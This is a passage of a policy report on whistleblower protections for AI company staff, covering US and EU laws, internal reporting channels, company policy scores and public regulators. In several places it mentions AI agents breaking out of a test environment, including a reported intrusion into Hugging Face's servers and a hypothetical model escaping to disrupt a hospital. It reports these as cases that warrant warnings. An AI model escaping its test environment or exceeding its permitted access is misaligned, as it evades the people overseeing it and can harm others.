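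In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added protection for contractors, but S. 1792 as introduced already names them. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment, SA 6115, as submitted on 24 June and "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators could call it up later. More than 200 amendments to the same bill were listed the same way that day.

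The amendment was still not law in early December, and its prospects looked poor. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the text that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed, which it said came from the committee's bill, reported on 16 June, and the bill that the House passed on 22 July. Grassley and Coons filed their amendment eight days after the committee reported its bill, so the amendment cannot have entered the agreed text through that bill. The House or the negotiators could have added the same protection separately. The committee's short announcement mentions no specific provisions, so it doesn't show whether they did.

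Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan took a broader approach in the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), they released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026 for comment before introducing a bill. Sayidali and colleagues credit it with a reasonable belief standard and protection for both internal and external reports, though they rank S. 1792 as the strongest proposal. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the override covered the duties in SB 53, California employees could no longer report breaches of those duties as violations, and would depend on whatever duties the federal law put in their place.

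On 23 July Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The sponsors' summary lists audits, incident reporting, risk frameworks and uniform national standards, but no whistleblower protection (as relayed by Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

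### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects an unusually wide range of people who report, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former staff, and people working for contractors and suppliers. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation because of the report. SB 53 does not protect them, although LawAI notes that both members of a couple often work in AI in the San Francisco area.

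The Directive is stricter about subject matter, because a report must concern a breach of EU law. Since 2 August 2026 that has included breaches of the AI Act. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and can report a breach that has not happened yet if it is very likely to happen. Acts that defeat the purpose of the rules also count as breaches, even if they comply with the wording.

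In practice this can come close to a danger standard, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignores a large danger may be in breach for that reason alone, though ignoring a small one is less likely to count as a breach. The protection comes from national laws that implement the Directive, and someone who works in San Francisco for a Californian company probably can't rely on them.

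### One warning under each law

A freelance tester paid directly by an AI company believes a model could escape its test environment, reach the internet and disrupt a hospital's computers. The tester expects that, at worst, about a dozen people would be hurt and the damage would be far below $1 billion. No law has been broken. The company has read the tester's warning and decided to continue without changes, so the tester takes it to a public authority that the relevant law recognises.

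The table shows whether each law or bill would forbid the company from punishing the tester, assuming it applied where the tester worked. The first column of answers covers the original case, and each of the other columns changes only one fact from that case. "Employee" means a member of the risk staff, the most favourable case under SB 53.

| Law or bill | Original case | Employee instead of contractor | More than 50 casualties | Company breached its published safety framework |
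|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No | No, because no law was broken | No | No, because the tester is a contractor |
| California SB 53 | No | No, because the harm is too small | No, because the tester is a contractor | No, because the tester is a contractor |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Depends on how independent the tester is | Yes | Depends on the same | Depends on the same |
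| S. 1792 (bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of the danger |
| Defence-bill amendment (not law) | As S. 1792 | As S. 1792 | As S. 1792 | As S. 1792 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Open until Congress settles the wording | Open | Open | Open |
| EU Directive with the AI Act | Doubtful without a likely breach | Doubtful | More likely | Likely, if the lapse also breaches the AI Act |

*A "yes" assumes that the tester's belief is reasonable and the danger specific enough. The New York and Illinois rows rest on those states' general whistleblower laws, with their frontier AI laws adding duties whose breach can be reported.*

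California's law would protect the tester only if the tester were an employee and the company had breached the framework, or if the tester were an employee in a risk role and the harm were larger. A contractor has no protection, however dangerous the model is or however many rules the company has broken, unless a court decides that the contractor is really an employee. LawAI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could make that argument.

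Reporting a breach of a published framework alone would also not protect the tester under S. 1792, because the bill covers violations of federal law and the duty to follow the framework comes from state law. The tester would still have to base a claim for protection on the danger, unless the company had also broken a federal rule, for instance by misleading its investors about the framework.

The example is close to what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. No injuries have been reported, and there is no evidence of damage near $1 billion. If an OpenAI employee had warned of exactly that intrusion and nothing worse, the warning would have fallen below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

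A tester who worked for an outside evaluator would have less protection under most of the American measures. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not protect evaluation organisations for reporting or for helping a government investigation. S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, so it would stop an evaluator from punishing its own staff but would not clearly stop the AI company from punishing them. An AI company cannot fire an evaluator's employee, but it can end the evaluator's access or decline to renew its contract, and employment law is poorly suited to preventing that. A law meant to protect evaluators would have to name those acts as retaliation.

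### When warning people is the job

Duty speech is what someone says as part of their ordinary work, such as a red-teamer's memo reporting that a model failed a test. If the law protects only people who step outside their role to raise an alarm, it doesn't protect the red-teamer for writing that memo. Staff whose job is to find dangers would then have the least protection, though they know the most about them.

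In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the best-known American decision on the subject, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A Los Angeles prosecutor had written a memo questioning the sworn statement behind a search warrant, and said his superiors punished him for it. The ruling does not apply to private companies, but courts have drawn similar lines when applying some employment statutes. In wage law, for example, several courts have held that managers who handle complaints as part of their job are protected only if they step outside that role.

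Federal courts also once held that the Whistleblower Protection Act did not protect federal employees for reports they made as part of their normal duties. Congress reversed this in 2012 but kept a special rule, now limited to people whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. They must show that the employer acted in reprisal, which is harder than meeting the usual test. The rule addresses a real problem, because if every test report is a protected disclosure, every dismissal of a tester follows one, and the timing is not evidence of reprisal. But applying the same rule to AI companies would impose the heavier burden on many safety researchers. A better answer is to protect the report in full and let the employer show that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

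Some state laws protect duty speech, meaning reports that employees make as part of their jobs, with a short phrase. California's section 1102.5 protects an employee "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", and New York's section 740 has a similar phrase. SB 53 defines covered employees by their responsibility for risk, so if a court excluded duty speech, the law's catastrophic-risk clause would protect almost no reports. S. 1792 does not address the question. Its protection for reports to supervisors could be read to include those made in routine work, but an employer could argue otherwise. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a phrase like California's.

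This wording would help the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 less than it seems. Under California law, talking to METR as part of his job would not in itself disqualify Tomek Korbak from protection. But METR is a nonprofit, and section 1102.5 protects only reports to public bodies and to certain people inside the company. None of the three publicly alleged a violation of law either. To protect such contacts, a legislator would have to add approved outside evaluators to the list of recipients and also protect speech that is part of an employee's job.

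### Whether a lower threshold would protect too much

Companies have reasons to want a narrow law. "Danger" is a vague word, and serious people disagree about whether AI development is safe at all. If any worry qualifies for protection, an employee who has lost an argument over a launch date or expects a bad performance review can turn the dispute into a legal claim. Managers may then hesitate to dismiss anyone on a safety team, and an agency with few technical staff may have to read hundreds of reports that amount to disagreement. As LawAI acknowledges, limiting catastrophic-risk reports to risk staff has a practical advantage, because those employees are probably the best placed to judge such risks and their reports should be better informed.

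LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's engineer and use whistleblowing as a pretext to collect trade secrets such as the rival's model weights and training methods. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. A public disclosure about a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it.

The argument about trade secrets is sound, but it concerns who receives the information, and raising the casualty figure would not stop an engineer from taking secrets to a competitor. A legislator can set a low threshold and still protect only confidential reports to an agency, a lawyer or a responsible person in the company, which leaves out disclosures to competitors and the public. S. 1792 takes roughly this approach, protecting reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and responsible people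 at the employer.

Federal experience addresses the worry about vague claims better than a casualty count does. The danger standard has applied to federal employees since 1978, and the Senate committee that proposed it illustrated its limits with two examples. An Environmental Protection Agency employee's general complaint that the agency does too little for the environment would not qualify, but a nuclear engineer's allegation that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate would. By the same reasoning, Jacob Coxon's statement that AI might wipe out humanity would probably fail because it identifies no specific danger, while a tester's report of a flaw in a particular test environment could pass.

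Courts have since asked how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. Sayidali and colleagues observe that courts have not required a catastrophe. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling *The Washington Post* in 2003 that cuts in patrols had made a parkway outside Washington more dangerous. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger, in this case traffic accidents.

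A casualty threshold, by contrast, requires an estimate that nobody can make well. Two competent testers might agree that a model can escape but differ by a factor of a hundred on how many people it would hurt. An employee who would have to defend an estimate of 51 casualties in court may decide to say nothing. Requiring only a reasonable belief helps partly, but the belief must still be about a harm of that size. SB 53 also sets a lower standard for using its mandatory internal channel than for protection against retaliation. LawAI notes that an employee may use the channel in good faith, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection if the company learns who they are.

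The danger standard has its own weakness for AI because courts give weight to likelihood and timing. A warning about a likely, modest harm next month is easier to defend than one about a small chance of an enormous harm in three years. Many of the worst AI risks are of the second kind, and an employer could call them speculative. SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" suits them better, but the law's additional requirement of a specific and substantial danger removes much of that advantage.

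A legislator could join the two standards with "or". The law would then protect reports of a substantial and specific danger of any size, and reports of a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe, even if that catastrophe is unlikely or some years away. Either kind of report would need to rest on a reasonable belief. A tester who could describe how a model might escape would be protected without having to guess how many people it would hurt.

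## Setting up a reporting channel inside an AI company

Most employees who notice a danger tell someone at work first, so the company usually gets the first chance to act. California now requires some AI companies to have an internal reporting channel but leaves most of its design to them.

### What SB 53 requires, and of which companies

SB 53 requires a company to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. The company must update the employee who reported every month on the investigation and its response. Every quarter, it must give a summary of reports and responses to its officers and directors, except any whom a report implicates (the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). It must also notify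 staff of their rights.

This duty binds only large frontier developers, those that exceed the law's thresholds for both computing power and revenue. OpenAI exceeds both, while xAI seemed to earn too little when LawAI checked in January 2026. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, so the duty probably binds xAI too. Anthropic, Google and Meta easily exceed the revenue threshold, so whether the duty binds them depends on how much computing power they have used to train a single model. Illinois's SB 315 contains a matching duty, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of nine AI companies.

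SB 53 doesn't define "reasonable". LawAI worries that a company could put the channel under its own lawyers or an executive whom staff might want to report. Either choice could deter people from using it.

### Who receives the report

OpenAI gives this job mainly to its Compliance team. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) allows staff to report misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, Security or Compliance, or through the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that Compliance manages. The company prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussion, but they can take these concerns to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

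OpenAI's reporting channels used to run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out. OpenAI's new policy reduces this conflict by giving Compliance the central role. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, could not tell from the policy how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

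Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In December 2025 that officer was Jared Kaplan, who is also the company's chief science officer. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). An employee who thinks the research leadership is rushing a model would therefore report to one of its members, or to another executive if the report is about the officer himself.

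Meta's planned reporting channel would have a similar problem. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it was writing a procedure for reports about catastrophic risk and breaches of its safety framework, and that all of these reports would go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These people can act quickly on a report, but they may also have made the decision being reported.

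Ganz and Koch recommend a channel that is independent of executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control, with an option to report directly to the board. To protect this independence, a board committee could have sole power to appoint, pay or dismiss the person who runs the channel. Executives would still need to hear about dangers, since they can stop a training run, but they wouldn't decide which reports deserve attention.

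### Keeping the reporter anonymous

OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line. Investigators can send questions through the service, and the reporter can answer without giving a name. These follow-up questions matter because anonymous first messages are often vague, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report.

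The software hides the sender's name, but the details in a report can still identify the sender. If five people saw a test fail, only about five people could have written an accurate account of it, and their manager may remember which of them objected. Safety teams are small and specialised, so this will happen often. LawAI expects that companies will usually be able to work out who reported, especially if they let only covered employees use the channel, and notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying. OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict the Integrity Line to covered employees.

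A company can take simple steps to make reporters harder to identify. It can open the channel to everyone, make trying to unmask a reporter a disciplinary offence, and have investigators request the records of several tests when they need only one. It can also let reporters decide how much risk to take. OpenAI promises staff in the European Union that, unless the law requires it, it won't pass on their identity, or details that could reveal it, without their explicit consent. It tells staff elsewhere only that it shares information with people who need to know. OpenAI could extend the European rule to everyone by moving a paragraph from the policy's appendix into its main text.

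None of this fully protects someone on a team of three. That person may have to choose between a report too general to investigate and one that identifies them. The channel's staff should explain this before the person sends details.

### Who investigates, and what they look for

OpenAI handles misconduct reports differently from safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, appoints an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the report concerned retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

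The section on AI safety concerns contains none of these deadlines, and OpenAI says its review of such a concern is not a formal investigation. The reviewers check whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. OpenAI's reason is that people can disagree about safety in good faith. Compliance staff also aren't in a position to overrule researchers on a technical question.

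But a bad decision can pass this test. Two employees reportedly warned OpenAI executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. The executives had the authority to decide, and the warning had given them the information, so a reviewer could have closed the matter without asking whether the tests were safe to run. Intentional violations of OpenAI's safety policies do count as misconduct and get a proper investigation, but employees may not get one if they can point only to a danger.

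A better review would also check whether the evidence supports the decision. That takes technical skill, and the people who have it often work alongside the team under review. The Future of Life Institute asked in its company survey how the people handling reports get expert help. The options included standing agreements with outside specialists and a budget to hire them without management's approval. None of the three published answers mentions either option, and all three describe relying on the company's own AI experts. An outside specialist on retainer, already under a confidentiality agreement and cleared to see test results, could start within a day or two.

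Conflicts of interest can also return when the company decides the outcome of a case. OpenAI's misconduct investigators discuss their findings with HR and then report to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. That works for expenses fraud, but if the complaint is that managers ignored a safety test to meet a launch date, the board committee should decide the outcome.

### What the board and the reporter hear

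OpenAI lets Compliance decide whether to take a safety concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Going to either of the first two may not resolve the concern, because leadership can override the advisory group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

SB 53's quarterly summaries ensure that directors eventually hear about reports even if Compliance doesn't escalate them. The summaries are useful for spotting patterns, such as four complaints about the same team, but too slow for a dispute about a launch. A report filed in January could reach directors in April, after customers have been using the model for two months. A company should therefore also notify the board committee immediately when someone reports that a model it is running, or is about to release, breaches the company's safety framework.

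The reporter needs to hear back too, because otherwise they can't tell whether anyone is acting on the report. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy omits the monthly updates to the reporter, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and annual notice of staff's rights that SB 53 requires. It also found no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, and its legal duties apply either way, but an employee who has read only the policy won't know what to expect. Anthropic scored zero in the *AI Safety Index* for deadlines to acknowledge reports and to give feedback.

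People who report concerns also have little recourse if they think the company's answer is wrong. The Future of Life Institute gave credit for an appeal process only to Google, which received five points out of ten. An appeal to a director who took no part in the original decision would be most valuable for safety concerns, because the first review may never have considered the danger itself.

### What companies publish

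In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. The campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies (Level 1) and also evidence of how their systems work (Level 2), such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of people who reported concerns and later left.

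OpenAI had already published a policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. Anthropic followed in December 2025, without a scandal or a regulator forcing it to. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Koch told Transformer about the letter but wouldn't name the company, because he was still trying to work with it.

The companies that keep their policies private have given few reasons. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), xAI explained that its policy "Only applies to xAI employees". That is largely true of any company's policy, and prospective employees may want to read it before they join. AIWI argues that these documents contain procedures and guarantees, not trade secrets, and that companies such as ASML and Heineken publish theirs. A more reasonable objection is that a published policy proves little,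 since a company can write a good one and ignore it. This is an argument for Level 2, which no AI company has reached. The standard is not unusual elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

The table shows what each company had made public by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, and the institute's score for the quality of each policy. The earlier scores come from the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

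| Company | What outsiders could read | Score, late 2025 | Score, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework only | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, but no whistleblowing policy | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A general policy that includes AI safety | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | A harassment policy and a code of conduct; the whistleblower policy is private | 2.2 | 4.7 |
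| xAI | A statement that staff have whistleblower protections | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics that refers to reporting rules | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy and an anonymous channel exist | Not rated | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Scores are out of 10.*

The institute produced these scores by rating 29 features of each policy from 0 to 10. It grouped the features into reporting channels, protection of reporters, investigations, governance of the system, and provisions specific to AI. Most of them came from the international standard ISO 37002, the EU Whistleblower Directive, and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce. A company got zero for any feature on which the institute found no information, so a low score can mean that the policy is bad or that it isn't public.

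The small differences among the top three scores mean very little. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, even though the Integrity Line offers it, according to OpenAI's policy. A full mark there would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. But OpenAI also got full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which AIWI couldn't find in the policy, and for prompt acknowledgement, which the policy promises only for misconduct reports. Google outscored OpenAI without publishing its policy, because the institute also counted companies' survey answers. Outsiders can't check Google's answers against its policy.

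A company's policy score can differ widely from its behaviour. Meta's score more than doubled in about half a year while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The Future of Life Institute records such cases under a separate heading, and its panel of seven experts considers them when grading governance and accountability as a whole. In that category, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four companies failed.

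The scores are more useful for showing what every company lacks. All nine got zero for measuring how well their system works, having an outsider certify it, and monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation. Anthropic has come closest to measuring how well its system works, by promising to check compliance with its policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called this promise a first for a frontier company but had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

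### Whether staff know and trust the channels

There is little direct evidence on AI companies. AIWI, a whistleblowing charity, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies and reports that a "large share" did not know of their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. In its anonymous survey, one person wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures, and another expected subtle consequences for using them rather than dismissal. AIWI gives no sample size for the interviews or the survey, and people who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity, so the answers are evidence that some staff are uninformed or afraid but can't be used to estimate how many.

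One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone had taken the training on internal reporting. If so, just learning how to report could mark an employee as a potential complainant. Requiring everyone to take the training would remove that signal.

The Future of Life Institute suggests a better measure, an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". No major AI company publishes one. A company could run one in a week, but it would have to report results only for large groups so that nobody could trace an answer to a small team.

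Larger samples exist for other industries. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This suggests that a board should not treat a lack of hotline reports as good news, though it doesn't prove that a channel prevents trouble, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid fines.

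According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Most people report internally first, including 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021, so internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if they faced no extra risk. The gap between 75% and 95% is consistent with some extra risk but can't measure it, because people who won awards may differ in many ways from people who suffered retaliation.

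### Staff who work with outside assessors

An internal reporting channel relies on a clear boundary between the company and outsiders, but that boundary is blurring now that OpenAI and Anthropic give embedded evaluators access to their staff and systems. Employees who work with these evaluators have to share sensitive information every day and need to know when they have shared too much.

OpenAI's policy offers little help to employees who share information with outside evaluators. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, along with using communication channels the company hasn't approved. It also promises that staff can go to an outside authority at any time without telling OpenAI, but this covers government bodies such as regulators, the police and Congress, not nonprofit evaluators such as METR. An employee who tells METR more than a manager expected therefore can't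 rely on that promise, and may not know whether the disclosure was authorised. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies, and gave Anthropic and Google full marks. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say the company objected to how they communicated with outsiders.

Clear rules on sharing information would protect both the company and its employees. Before an assessment begins, the company could write down what staff may share, with whom and on which systems, and name someone who will answer questions within a day. It could also promise not to punish anyone who followed that person's written advice. If the company later suspected a leak, it would have a definite rule to enforce, and employees who had followed the rule could prove it.

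Outside workers need access to the channel too. Anthropic's policy seems to let research partners and evaluation organisations report through its channel, though AIWI was still trying to confirm the exact scope. OpenAI asks contract staff to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. But a contracting firm that depends on OpenAI's business has a reason to play down what its staff report.

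### Whether the company should hear first

Companies have good reasons to want to hear a concern before anyone else. They can act fastest, because an executive can halt a test the same afternoon, while an agency would first have to find out what the test was. OpenAI calls discussing safety concerns a "high context endeavor", and a colleague may know the explanation for a result that alarms one engineer. Test results can also show how to misuse a model, and someone could steal any additional copy of them. Transformer reports that executives also fear staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

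These reasons justify encouraging people to report internally, but not requiring it. Speed helps only if the company acts on the report, and in the Hugging Face case the executives reportedly heard the warning months in advance. Context is less useful when the people who can supply it made the disputed decision. The security argument is much stronger against publication than against a confidential report to an agency that can protect what it receives.

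An employee who reports internally first can also lose legal protection. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation doesn't cover people who have reported to their employer but not to the SEC. A company's own promise is a poor substitute. AIWI warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they say so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. It recommends getting independent legal advice before reporting a serious concern internally.

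The companies' formal position is less restrictive than their executives' worries suggest. SB 53 lets covered employees choose between internal and external reporting, and OpenAI's policy doesn't require them to notify the company or report internally before going outside. The best rule for a company is to keep that freedom and give employees a good reason to report internally first. It could promise to have a qualified person assess any urgent safety concern within two working days, and tell the reporter in writing what the company will do and by when. An employee who gets a serious answer that quickly has less reason to go elsewhere. If the answer is late or inadequate, the employee can take the written record to an authority.

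## Choosing the public body that receives reports

An employee whose company has ignored a warning has to decide which public authority to try next. When the "Right to Warn" letter appeared in June 2024, no authority had the specific job of hearing AI employees' concerns. The European Union now has one, although campaigners still sometimes say that none exists. California has named a body to receive reports but has not clearly given it the means to act on dangers that break no law. The US federal government has no such authority, and the United Kingdom appears to have none either.

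### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) called it the first channel in the world dedicated to AI professionals, but AIWI isn't a neutral judge because it advised on drafting the tool's policies. Employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional connection to a provider can use it, even if they work outside the EU. They can send documents in any official EU language, and the Office can ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

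Pingen (2026) reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that the AI Office has committed to confirming receipt within seven working days, telling the reporter within 14 working days whether it has authority over the matter, and giving feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent to pass identifying details to third parties. The AI Office adopted these confidentiality rules voluntarily, although EU law imposes such rules on national authorities.

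The Office's authority covers general-purpose models and some of the products built on them. These include products a company builds on its own model, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and the Office refers misdirected reports to them. The Commission also runs a separate complaints tool. Complainants must identify themselves to use it, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page, so an engineer who fills in that form by mistake gives up anonymity.

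For its first eight months the tool served an office that couldn't compel companies to do anything. That changed on 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand documents, test a model with access to its source code, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, that would be more than €9 billion, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

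The European Commission's guidance on its enforcement powers describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool of choice, so the Office will often respond to a report by talking to the employer before using any of these powers. To avoid exposing its source, the Office, like a company's own investigators, would have to ask about several tests at once or wait for a routine review.

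The EU AI Office's staff is small for the job but more technical than that of most regulators. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office has 145 people, including 38 who work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants early and active enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

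The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives no figures for reports, investigations or outcomes, so nobody outside the Commission can yet judge how well the tool works.

It is also uncertain what the Office can act on. In a guide to the EU Whistleblower Directive, Koivula and Koch write that it is unclear whether the Directive will protect reports of risks arising only from a company's internal use of a model. OpenAI was testing the models that broke into Hugging Face. A warning about such a test would now reach an office with real powers, but the company could dispute whether the AI Act applies before a model goes on the market.

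An employee in California can still have good reasons to report to the Office in Brussels, which understands the subject and promises confidentiality, but EU law won't protect that employee from dismissal. AIWI suggests that US staff might qualify for protection through the SEC if their information shows that the company misled shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure and a lawyer.

### California's two offices

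The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) names two outside recipients for employees' reports of catastrophic risk, the Attorney General and "a federal authority". Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* found it unclear whether the law means the state or federal Attorney General. The state Attorney General is the more natural reading, because the law directs staff to a hotline run by that office.

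Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. But as LawAI points out, the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law. Its hotline refers callers to the appropriate government authority, but there may not be one for such a danger.

The Attorney General's office also needs staff who can interpret safety tests, but SB 53 gave it the job of receiving reports without appropriating money for it. A California Legislature analysis of another AI bill, SB 69, gives a rough idea of what a serious programme would cost. The state's justice department, which the Attorney General heads, estimated that it would need 28 staff and $7 million a year, including outside consultants to provide AI expertise and train staff. SB 69 gave the department different work, so the cost of handling reports could differ, but the estimate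 is small compared with the revenue of any large developer.

Developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) reports of critical safety incidents and, usually every three months, summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Members of the public can also report incidents through an online portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law requires Cal OES to review what developers send but provides only that it "may" review reports from the public, so an employee who uses the public form can't count on anyone reading it.

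LawAI found that the emergency office lacks clear powers to make a company change what it is doing. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who warns the office about a danger that involves no violation of the law.

The Attorney General receives employees' warnings, while the emergency office holds the company's own account of the same risks. This split is awkward because comparing the two would be the quickest way to spot a false statement. Under an earlier draft of the law, according to a California State Assembly analysis, the Attorney General would also have handled incident reports. The final law allows the two offices to share employees' reports but doesn't require it. They could fix this without new legislation by agreeing in writing that the Attorney General's staff may check every credible warning against the emergency office's files.

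On paper, California has a clearer mandate than the EU over dangerous internal tests, although the EU has stronger powers and the specialists. SB 53 explicitly requires a large developer's safety framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI's framework promised adequate monitoring, they could have reported a violation of state law to an official able to sue over it.

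California law exempts employees' reports from public records requests, but LawAI notes that it doesn't require either office to accept anonymous reports or keep a reporter's name confidential. The Attorney General must publish anonymised figures on employee reports every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. These figures should give the public its first official count of how many AI employees make reports in California.

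### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will create an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department will receive companies' incident reports, and the new office and the state's Attorney General will each enforce some of the duties on large developers (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). The office will also evaluate those developers and publish annual reports (*What rules has New York placed on AI*, 2025), and it can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

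As of early December 2026 the Act hasn't taken effect, so the office is still only planned and can't yet receive reports. Employees will be able to report to it under the state's general whistleblower law. The office could also use its power to make rules to try to set up a confidential channel for insiders in its first months, without waiting for the legislature, an opportunity California's agencies lack.

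Illinois has adopted a framework similar to SB 53. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency, so an employee doesn't lose protection by choosing the wrong one. But an engineer still has to find the agency that would understand the report.

### Federal options in the United States

LawAI concluded in early 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks that SB 53 describes. Employees can choose from several bodies that each cover part of the problem.

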